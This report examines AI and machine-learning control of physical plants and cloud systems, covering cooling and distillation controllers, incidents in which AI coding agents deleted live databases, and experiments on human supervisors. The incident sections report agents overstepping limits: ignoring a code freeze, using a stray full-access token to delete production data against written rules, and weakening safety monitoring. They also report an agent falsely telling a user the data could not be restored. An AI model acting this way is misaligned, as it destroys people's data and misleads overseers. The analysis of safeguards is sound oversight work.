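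*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, urges the US government to support AI-enabled defences in operational technology (OT). But a defence that isolates or reboots an OT controller takes a physical action that can stop a plant, as the controller faults in the Triton attack did.

*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a defence agent that decides by itself whether to reset parts of an industrial network. Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden built a replica of such a network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks, and attacked it repeatedly over 14 days of running time. The agent counts packets at six points in the network and uses the counts to estimate how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, reset one supervisory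 computer or one tank process, or reset every computer in the supervisory and control networks. A reset restarts the target, renews its credentials and changes its network address.

The best version performed almost as well as an agent that could see the true state of the network. However, it relied on a model of the attacker's behavior, which a real plant would not have. The researchers did not test it on other networks or attacks, and they left operational safety for future work.

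By the definition used here, this agent is a control application, even though its purpose is security. None of its six inputs is a water level, so it cannot detect when a restart would be unsafe. In the solvent tank example, a one-minute restart that leaves the pump at the wrong rate of 200 raises the level by 10 centimetres, which is harmless at 6 metres but not when the tank is nearly full. An intruder who learns which traffic triggers a reset could also send it repeatedly to keep stopping the plant.

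Cutting the link between the control room and a pump's controller usually leaves the pump running at its last setting, but operators can no longer monitor it from there. So they may need someone at the pump with a radio before the security team disconnects anything.

Someone therefore has to be responsible for each defensive action. If the action affects the physical process, that should probably be whoever is responsible for operating the process, since a security analyst may not know what the pump is doing. Blocking a remote login can usually be automatic, provided that people on site can still run the plant. Restarting a controller should normally wait for the shift supervisor. If an attack would cause harm before anyone could respond, the operating company can approve the restart in advance, as it does for an automatic safety trip, after engineers have checked what every valve and pump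 does while the controller is off. A small dam may have neither a shift supervisor nor a security team, so its owner has to agree with the supplier in advance who is allowed to disconnect the valve and who will close it in person.

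## Cooling and chemical plants run by machine learning

The defence agent from KTH acted only on a replica, but controllers that learn from data have run real equipment since at least 2018, when Google announced that it had given one direct control of its data-centre cooling. A Japanese chemical plant followed in 2022. In both cases, the software at first only proposed actions, which people checked, and later controlled the equipment directly.

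### From advice to direct control at Google

A data centre removes heat from its servers with pumps, cooling towers and chillers, which are large refrigeration machines that cool water. Their settings affect each other, and the best combination changes with the weather. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how efficiently a data centre would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended settings would not break an operating limit. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves.

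Evans and Gao (2016) based the 40% figure in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* on a test at a live data centre, where they turned the recommendations on and off. They also reported a 15% reduction in overhead, the energy a data centre uses beyond what its computers need. If the computers use 100 units and the whole building uses 112, the overhead falls from 12 units to 10.2. Data Centre Magazine (2026) cites both figures but describes the second as a 15% improvement in the building's total energy use relative to its computers. That would reduce the total from 112 units to about 95, which is less than the computers alone use.

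*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's data centre operators liked the energy savings but found that carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The direct control system that followed makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Spending two minutes checking each one would take an operator more than nine and a half hours a day. Approving every action would have become either a full-time job or a formality, so Google moved its operators from approving each action ("in the loop") to supervising the system and intervening when needed ("on the loop").

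### How a cooling command reaches the equipment

In Google's system, a command passes through these steps:

1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors and predicts the effect of many possible actions on energy use and temperature.
2. It discards actions that would break limits set by the data centre's operators, and actions in which it has low confidence.
3. It sends the action with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre.
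4. The local control system checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out.
5. If monitoring shows that the AI has broken a safety limit, the system switches automatically to a neutral state. The change is smooth, to avoid a jolt to the equipment, and conventional rules are available as a back-up.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence over the AI's.

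More detail is available for a later system with a similar algorithm, which DeepMind and Google tested with the building-management company Trane on a university's cooling plant and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. As Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain, ten neural networks of the same design make each prediction. They start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so they tend to disagree about situations that the data covers poorly. The system keeps an action only if

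average prediction + spread of the predictions ≤ limit

where the spread is the standard deviation across the ten networks. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7°C and the average prediction is 6.8°C. With a spread of 0.1 the action passes, at 6.9. With a spread of 0.4 it comes to 7.2, and the system discards it.

This catches only errors on which the networks disagree. If a faulty sensor causes all ten to make the same error, their predictions differ little and the action passes. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day, the system also favoured promising actions with uncertain results so that it could learn from them, though these still had to stay within the limits. Experimenting on a live plant seems reasonable when the plant cools a shopping centre, but it would be much harder to defend in a process where one untried setting could start a fire.

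Conventional control was the default at both sites, and the AI could take over only after a site operator flipped a switch. Conventional control resumed automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either DeepMind's team or Trane could also end AI control manually if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, but only Trane could then turn it back on. Chemical plants similarly allow many people to stop the process but few to restart it.

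Writing down the limits was difficult. The system had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. The building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of the limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too, and the engineers relaxed them. These mistakes were noticed because they restricted the AI. A missing limit could go unnoticed because it would not restrict the AI, which is a good reason to keep an operator watching even when the software checks every command.

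### How much energy the cooling systems saved

Google measured the savings itself, and Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency improved by 12% when direct control began and by around 30% after nine months, compared with the data centres' past performance. A before-and-after comparison can include the effects of other changes, such as new equipment. These figures are also not comparable with the 40% from 2016, which came from switching recommendations on and off at one site.

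The tests with Trane had a better design. The AI and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months, and the researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. DeepMind, Google and Trane measured the results themselves, so this was not an independent evaluation either, but they had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. An ordinary building would probably save closer to 9% to 13% than 30% or 40%.

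*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this evidence comes from two field experiments rather than a lasting, broad rollout. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, here the lowest energy use. The survey doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed case, because their controller might only predict the results of possible settings and choose the best. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Whether a controller uses reinforcement learning makes little difference to oversight, since either kind changes the settings without human approval.

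### A distillation column in Japan

The industrial automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR used a reinforcement-learning controller to run part of a distillation column, which separates substances by their boiling points. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), it controlled two valves on a column for butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. Experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand. Conventional automatic control could not keep the liquid at the right level, maintain product quality and use as much waste heat as possible when rain or snow suddenly changed the temperature.

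The project took 18 months, most of it before the AI operated any valves. According to Yokogawa (2022), the algorithm first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers checked the resulting controller against past operating data, including how it would have handled problems. They then gave it live data, and veteran operators judged whether its instructions were satisfactory. It then controlled the column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

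Yokogawa's ordinary control system, CENTUM VP, continued to manage the plant. The emergency shutdown and fire protection systems stayed in place, along with the existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met. The companies also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. Operators monitored the column, and Yokogawa reports that they basically did not have to intervene.

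The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in total. By then the plant belonged to ENEOS Materials, which formally adopted the controller in March 2023. In their joint announcement, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials report that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level. They also say that it coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and that the same model still worked after engineers modified the plant. These results come from the supplier and its customer. The steam comparison is with earlier manual operation, so part of the saving could have other causes.

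| | Google's data centres | Two sites with Trane | ENEOS column |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI controls | Cooling equipment | 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps | Two valves |
| What it replaced | Operators carrying out AI advice | Conventional automatic control | Operators setting valves by hand |
| What takes over if it stops | Conventional rules | Conventional rules | Probably the operators |
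| Checks or protection outside the AI | Limits in the local control system | Safety checks in the building's control system | Interlocks and emergency shutdown |
| Reported saving | About 30% compared with the past | 9% and 13% compared with conventional control | 40% of steam compared with manual control |

The ENEOS column has the weakest fallback in the table. When the AI stops at a data centre, another program takes over, but no conventional program could do the job at the column. The operators presumably have to set the valves themselves, and they may lose that skill if the AI does the work for years. Yokogawa says that ending manual inputs reduces stress and human error. That is probably true on most days, but regular practice at manual control becomes more important when operators no longer do it as part of their work.

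### What made direct control acceptable

Cooling and distillation are fairly slow processes. In a hypothetical data centre, servers give off 2 megawatts of heat into a loop holding 200 cubic metres of water. If cooling stops completely, the water warms by one degree about every 7 minutes. If the servers can tolerate a rise of 5 degrees, operators have 35 minutes, or seven of the AI's decisions, to notice the failure and switch to conventional control. With only 20 cubic metres of water, they would have three and a half minutes, and the right to leave AI control at any time would offer little protection because the damage could be done before the AI's next decision.

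The controllers could also act only within narrow ranges. At one of the Trane sites, for example, the AI could set the chillers to between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C), and chillers could not switch on or off more than once in two hours. Hand-written rules determined how many chillers ran. These limits reduced both the harm a single bad decision could do and the number of bad decisions the AI would make. The conventional controller had rarely varied its settings, so the historical data showed little about the effects of other settings, and early versions of the model often made predictions that didn't account for the AI's own actions. Narrow ranges can also reduce energy savings, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that Google gave up some savings for safety and reliability.

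A fallback is useful only if it works on the day it takes over. The tests with Trane happened to be a good check of this, because control switched between machine learning and the conventional system every day for three months. In permanent use, conventional control might sit idle for a year while engineers replace pumps and recalibrate sensors, and nobody would notice that its settings were out of date. Without a fallback, the equipment would probably stay at its last settings, which might be fine on a mild night but not on a hot afternoon when demand is rising. A company that relies on conventional control as a backup should run it regularly, even though this uses more energy.

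Protection has to work even when the AI and its limits are both wrong. Luo and colleagues found sensors that were stuck, had drifted or gave physically impossible values. In one case a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, and the AI learned to compensate by setting the chiller 2°F higher. This was correct because the main sensor was the one that mattered. If the main sensor had been wrong, the AI would have adjusted the plant to a false reading, and every limit that used this sensor would have allowed it, as with the stuck gauge at Buncefield. A second check on each command, like Google's, does not help if it uses the same reading.

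Independent protection seems the most important of these conditions at a chemical plant, where a failure could cause a fire. In a data centre, losing the other three would mostly lead to high energy bills and overheated servers. A column containing flammable gas would be unacceptable without a separate emergency shutdown, however well the AI had performed in a 35-day trial, because so short a trial gives almost no evidence about faults that occur once in ten years.

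### Learned controllers in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa has since moved to a larger and more dangerous process. In October 2025 it announced that several coordinated AI controllers were directly running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process typically uses chemicals called amines to remove carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) calls the controllers "agents", but they use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm that controls the ENEOS column and are not language models.

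The companies again trained the AI on a simulator, evaluated it and kept the plant's existing safety functions. They introduced it in three phases, one part of the process at a time. In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened manually much less. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

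The technology is now also a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its control system with built-in AI functions, on sale from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA reports that the AI runs inside the controller that handles the plant's ordinary control loops, and that operators follow it from their usual screens like any other loop. Because it runs in the controller, it doesn't need a cloud connection, unlike Google's system. A second function, which by itself only provides information, estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows and shows how much each measurement contributed to the estimate.

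Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so AI control could spread to many more plants, although the launch does not show how many will adopt it. At those that do, the staged testing will depend on the plant's own engineers and how much time they have. The ENEOS simulator was built from design information, whereas PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes a newer process that starts with two years of a plant's operating history. Such data shows how the plant really behaves, but two good years may not include a serious fault, so engineers would have to add faults to the simulator themselves.

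Suppliers are also bringing language models closer to plant controls. In July 2026, Hitachi (2026) announced that it would work with NVIDIA on a platform where several AI agents coordinate and control industrial equipment, using NVIDIA's Nemotron language models among other tools. The companies intend to validate the control in digital twins first. This is a development plan, so there are no operating results to compare with those from ENEOS or Fadhili. The automation company Emerson has launched AI agents for its Ovation control system, which power stations and waterworks use. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) describes their purpose as helping operators resolve issues faster, which suggests that the agents provide information rather than control equipment.

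The controller on the ENEOS column can move only two valves, regardless of what it has learned. A language-model agent with a general tool for changing set points could adjust any equipment the tool can reach. Engineers would have to set narrow ranges for the set points in the control system, where the agent cannot change them, and give the agent write access to only a few settings at first.

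## Cloud services: AI agents with access to live systems

Operational infrastructure can include online databases. A car rental company, for example, cannot hand over its cars if its bookings database disappears. Engineers call the systems that customers depend on the live or production environment. They keep separate copies for testing, one of which is often called staging. A program that can change the live environment is a control application, even if it changes only data.

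AI coding agents increasingly have access to live systems. They write code, run commands and send requests to cloud providers, which rent out computers and storage. A single request can delete a database. Unlike a solvent spill, a deletion can be reversed if the company has copied the data beforehand.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform also held the app's database. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a database of executive contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

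The agent could write directly to the live database because Replit did not yet automatically separate the live database from the development version. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning no changes at all, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin could have refused, but the agent did not ask him. The freeze and the rule were only instructions to the agent, and the platform did not enforce them.

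The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. Lemkin's posts about the deletion and the restoration, both reproduced by LatestLY, are dated 18 July, so recovery probably took less than a day. Accounts differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune (2025) says that Lemkin recovered it manually, Lemkin wrote that Replit's rollback function had worked, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described a one-click restore.

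The data was always recoverable, but the agent's false claim to the contrary was still dangerous, because a user who believes such a claim may give up on the data. The Stack treated the affair as a social media storm and faulted Lemkin for believing the agent. But people who need to reverse an agent's action should have a way to check what is possible without asking the agent.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

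The second case involves Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent change a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

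According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Changes like this normally needed a second person's approval, but this one did not. The engineer could presumably have refused the change, since Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon has not said publicly whether the engineer had turned this setting off or approved the plan.

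Amazon blames "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and says that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. A spokesperson called the event brief but did not say how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another AI tool, which AWS told GeekWire happened elsewhere in Amazon.

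Amazon is right that access settings could have prevented the interruption, because with narrower permissions the command would have failed whether a person or an AI agent issued it. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

But the access settings explain only why the deletion was possible, not why the agent chose it. The agent's choice corresponds to the initiating event in the tank calculation for chemical plants, and the permissions to a layer of protection that failed. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Even if agents make no more mistakes per command than engineers, they can make more in total because they can issue far more commands. Suppose one command in 100,000 is a destructive mistake.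 An engineer who runs 100 commands a day would make one about every four working years, while a group of agents that runs 10,000 a day would make one every ten days.

AWS's own chief executive, Matt Garman, has made a similar argument. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes Garman as saying that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 loops. (If the errors are independent, the exact figure is nearer 37%.)

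"User error" also seems a poor description of what went wrong. One engineer may have had the wrong role, but AWS had decided that an agent should inherit that role, and no second person approved the change. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder finds this requirement hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation. The two are partly consistent, since review also catches human mistakes, but the requirement does suggest that the missing approval mattered as well as the permissions.

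### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Its founder describes the deletion in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The cloud provider, Railway, gave its side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

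An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk), using a token, or password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent's single request to Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

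Nobody had a chance to refuse the deletion, because Railway's API asked for no confirmation and the agent did not consult anyone at PocketOS. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but both companies agree on the command it sent.

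The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest of the data. It later recovered the database, but neither account gives the total recovery time.

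The two accounts conflict on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular uses. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, as Railway's documentation warned. According to Abdelwahab, they only looked unavailable, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. The recovery supports Railway's account of the backups. However, Railway could not confirm for 30 hours that it had a backup, which left the people at the rental desk with little help during that time.

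### Who holds approval authority

On a power grid, the authority to open a line belongs to a certified person, while in a cloud service the authority to make changes belongs, in effect, to any person or program with a valid credential. Abdelwahab describes the rule on Railway as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a mutation is a request that changes something. This worked reasonably well when the credential holders were engineers, or scripts that did the same thing every time. Crane unintentionally gave an agent the authority to delete the database by leaving a powerful token where the agent could read it.

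The account's owner assigns authority by deciding what each credential covers. On Railway, a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project. Owners can also restrict an environment so that ordinary team members can send new code to it but cannot see its settings. Similar settings give human reviewers their authority by specifying whose approval the system will accept before a change goes live.

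A general instruction is a poor way to grant permission. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discusses a smaller case from August, in which an assistant asked to book gym classes also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The user had not explicitly approved the removal. Permission for a critical action should therefore name the action and its target and expire after use, as it does in the assistant tested on a model of the Greek grid.

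### One deletion request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an agent is clearing out old test data for a booking company. It asks to delete a volume that it takes for a test copy but that holds the live bookings. Six protections could stop the request or limit the damage:

| Protection | What happens to the request | How the data could still be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live environments | The agent's login works only in the test environment, so the provider refuses | The agent finds a live credential in a file |
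| Short-lived, narrow credentials | The credential has expired or never covered deletion, so the provider refuses | Someone issued a permanent one with full access to save time |
| Peer review | Another engineer reads the planned change and sees that the volume received a booking two minutes ago | The reviewer reads only the agent's summary |
| Second approver | The person responsible for the database must approve this particular deletion | The approver assumes that the reviewer has checked |
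| Delayed deletion | The volume goes offline, but the provider keeps the data for 48 hours | Nobody notices in time |
| Tested backup | Staff restore last night's copy | The copy is old, incomplete or deleted too |

The first two protections need no human decision at the time, so they cause little delay and work equally well at any hour. They depend on keeping the agent out of the live system, and labels alone do not ensure that. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

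Peer review, like management of change in a chemical plant, examines a planned change before anyone carries it out. The second approver decides later, when the command is about to run, and needs a separate login that the agent cannot use. Requiring the user to type "DELETE" may stop a careless engineer, but an agent can type it too. Crane therefore asks for confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example by text message.

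Delayed deletion gives people time to find a mistake that everyone has approved. The timing condition for the solvent tank applies here too, with the length of the delay in place of the process safety time. Suppose a volume is deleted at 14:00 on a Friday, with a 48-hour delay before the data is permanently erased. If the booking site uses the volume, the site fails immediately, somebody investigates, and an engineer restores the volume within the hour. If the volume holds invoices that staff open only on Monday mornings, they notice at 09:00 on Monday, 19 hours after the data was erased. The delay should therefore be longer than the longest normal gap between uses. A delay also keeps data that a company wants erased quickly, such as a file of leaked passwords.

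If the delay fails too, restoring a backup made at 02:00 on Friday loses 12 hours of bookings. The backup must not depend on the credential or account that controls the original. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a case with this weakness. Google Cloud deleted an Australian fund's systems, and copies in other regions did not help, but a backup with another company did. Only a trial restoration shows that a backup works. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The show reportedly could not air, which implies that there was no usable copy.

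Most deletions need only some of these protections. An agent that removes a temporary test volume it created an hour earlier should not have to wait for two people to approve it. For a live database, all six seem worth having, because one mistake can defeat several at once. In the PocketOS case, the token bypassed the separation of environments, the narrow credentials and the delay.

### What the companies changed

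After its agent deleted live data, Replit began to separate development and live databases automatically. It also improved its restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. With these changes, the platform enforces a restriction that had been only an instruction in the conversation.

Railway already delayed deletions that people made on its website by 48 hours. Deletions requested through the API took effect at once, although the agents and other programs that use it act faster and less carefully than people. Railway now applies the delay to both, and to the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab writes that the same problem cannot happen again. That may be true of deleted volumes, but an agent with access could still erase the records inside a database without deleting the volume.

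Railway also recommends connecting agents through a dedicated server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that claim is too strong. The agent at PocketOS caused the damage by bypassing the safer routes, and another agent could do the same if it found a powerful token on the user's computer.

AWS has addressed the inherited permissions that contributed to the Kiro incident. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that in December 2026 AWS previewed a way to give each agent its own identity. An engineer could then have permission to delete a live environment without every tool they run inheriting that permission.

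It is less clear what Amazon's retail business changed after several outages in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout for six hours. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false, that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code.

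Internal documents differ from Amazon's account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. According to NDTV, later reports described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, with two reviews and written documentation before each change. Amazon's denial and the reports of this rule could both be accurate if the two reviews applied to all changes, whether or not an engineer had used AI. The evidence for a rule specifically about AI comes from leaked messages, so such a rule is best treated as reported but disputed.

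In the one outage that Amazon connects to AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that an informational agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Restricting the agent's write access would not have prevented the outage, because the engineer made the change. A second engineer who knew the system might have caught the error.

### The cost in speed

The extra checks, which Treadwell called "controlled friction", can take a lot of engineers' time. If agents on a hypothetical team propose 60 changes a day and each change needs two 15-minute reviews, the reviews take 30 hours a day, or the full working time of about four engineers. Last Week in AWS objects that Amazon has been laying off the people it would need for this. Roytburg puts the cuts at roughly 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026.

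Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users also feel that waiting for approval defeats the purpose of automation. This may lead developers to skip checks. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells code-scanning software, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

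AWS wants to replace some of these approvals with its Greenlight service, which it released in preview on 1 December 2026. A company writes down what its agents may do, and the service turns this into formal rules. Greenlight then blocks any agent request that breaks the rules, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). The company can use mathematical proof, instead of testing individual scenarios, to check that its agents will stay within the rules.

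This could make many routine approvals unnecessary, but a proof covers only the written rules. If the rules let an agent delete old volumes and the live database is mislabeled as one, they also let the agent delete the database. The service presumably also cannot block a request that bypasses it, such as one sent directly to another provider with a stray token. Requiring a second approver and a delay for deletions in live systems still seems worthwhile, since few such requests are urgent.

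## Experiments on people who supervise and approve

Many of the protections described so far rely on a person in the loop or on the loop. Researchers can plant a bad action to test whether that person would catch it. They did this long before AI agents existed, mostly with students and pilots in simulators.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its job. The argument has five premises:

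1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. What remains is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation.
3. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may do the same.
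4. People learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results. They forget much of what they learn only in a classroom.
5. Someone who has been running the process knows its current state and what it is likely to do next. Someone who takes over suddenly does not. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process.

Automation leaves people with the rare, hard cases and takes away the practice they need to handle them. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

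People also struggle to monitor a display where little happens. In experiments that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on one for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and nobody did in Ohio in 2003. Making operators write down readings is not a reliable solution, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

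The paper draws on earlier studies and reports no experiment of its own. Its argument applies only where a person has to take over, and Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for plants that can shut down simply and cheaply. The argument fits the ENEOS distillation column better, because its operators are probably the AI's only fallback. Even practised operators can intervene badly, as the trained and licensed crew at Three Mile Island did.

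### Missed events and wrong advice

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured the two errors that automation bias causes, missing events and following wrong advice. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, evidently describes the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to press. It was right on 88 events, silent on 6 and wrong on 6. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students could have caught every error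 by checking the gauges and map.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid did better overall. They got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right, but about 6 fewer of the other 12. If an error on one of those 12 events does more than about twice the damage of an error on an ordinary event, the aid did more harm than good.

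The students estimated on average that the aid was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. Yet they often followed it when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate. Those who felt they could leave responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

Professionals have made mistakes similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little to lose. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator test in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

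A real plant is probably a harder test than the student experiment in one respect. People who see an aid fail on 12 events out of 100 are often reminded that it can fail, while people whose system is wrong once a month rarely are.

### AI advice in a control room

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested AI advice on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed results from 87. The participants, divided into four groups, dealt with three faults. One group had ordinary alarms, and another had alarms filtered by importance. A third had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected the fault early, explained the possible consequences and listed the recovery steps.

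With the AI, participants recovered faster from the two simpler faults, a failed pressure control and a failed nitrogen supply. But error rates, which roughly measured how many participants failed to keep the plant under control, did not change significantly for any fault. In the hardest case, a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms, the AI's only significant effect was that participants acknowledged more alarms, whereas filtering the alarms reduced errors. For severe faults, a plant might gain more from filtering its alarms than from adding an AI adviser, although groups of 21 to 23 people are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the AI. The experiment does not show how often operators would follow bad advice.

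People also make mistakes when no AI is advising them. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) reports 22 errors in 518 simulated tasks, or 4.25%, including clicks on the wrong button and wrongly copied values. A person who approves actions on a screen can make the same mistakes.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how AI advice affected medical experts' assessments of tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, the experts gave up a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice, and in another 29 the AI corrected their mistake. This 7% can't be compared with the students' 65%, because the AI was right in some of the 560 assessments. The experts had also made their own estimate first, which may have made them harder to mislead.

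### What approval rates show

Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes software and runs commands, used to ask the user's permission by default before many of its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Users who approve 97% of requests are not necessarily careless, because most requests may be harmless. If one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of requests and someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%, so approval rates can hardly distinguish the two. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they apparently read some of what it shows them. But people can reject a safe plan because they dislike its design.

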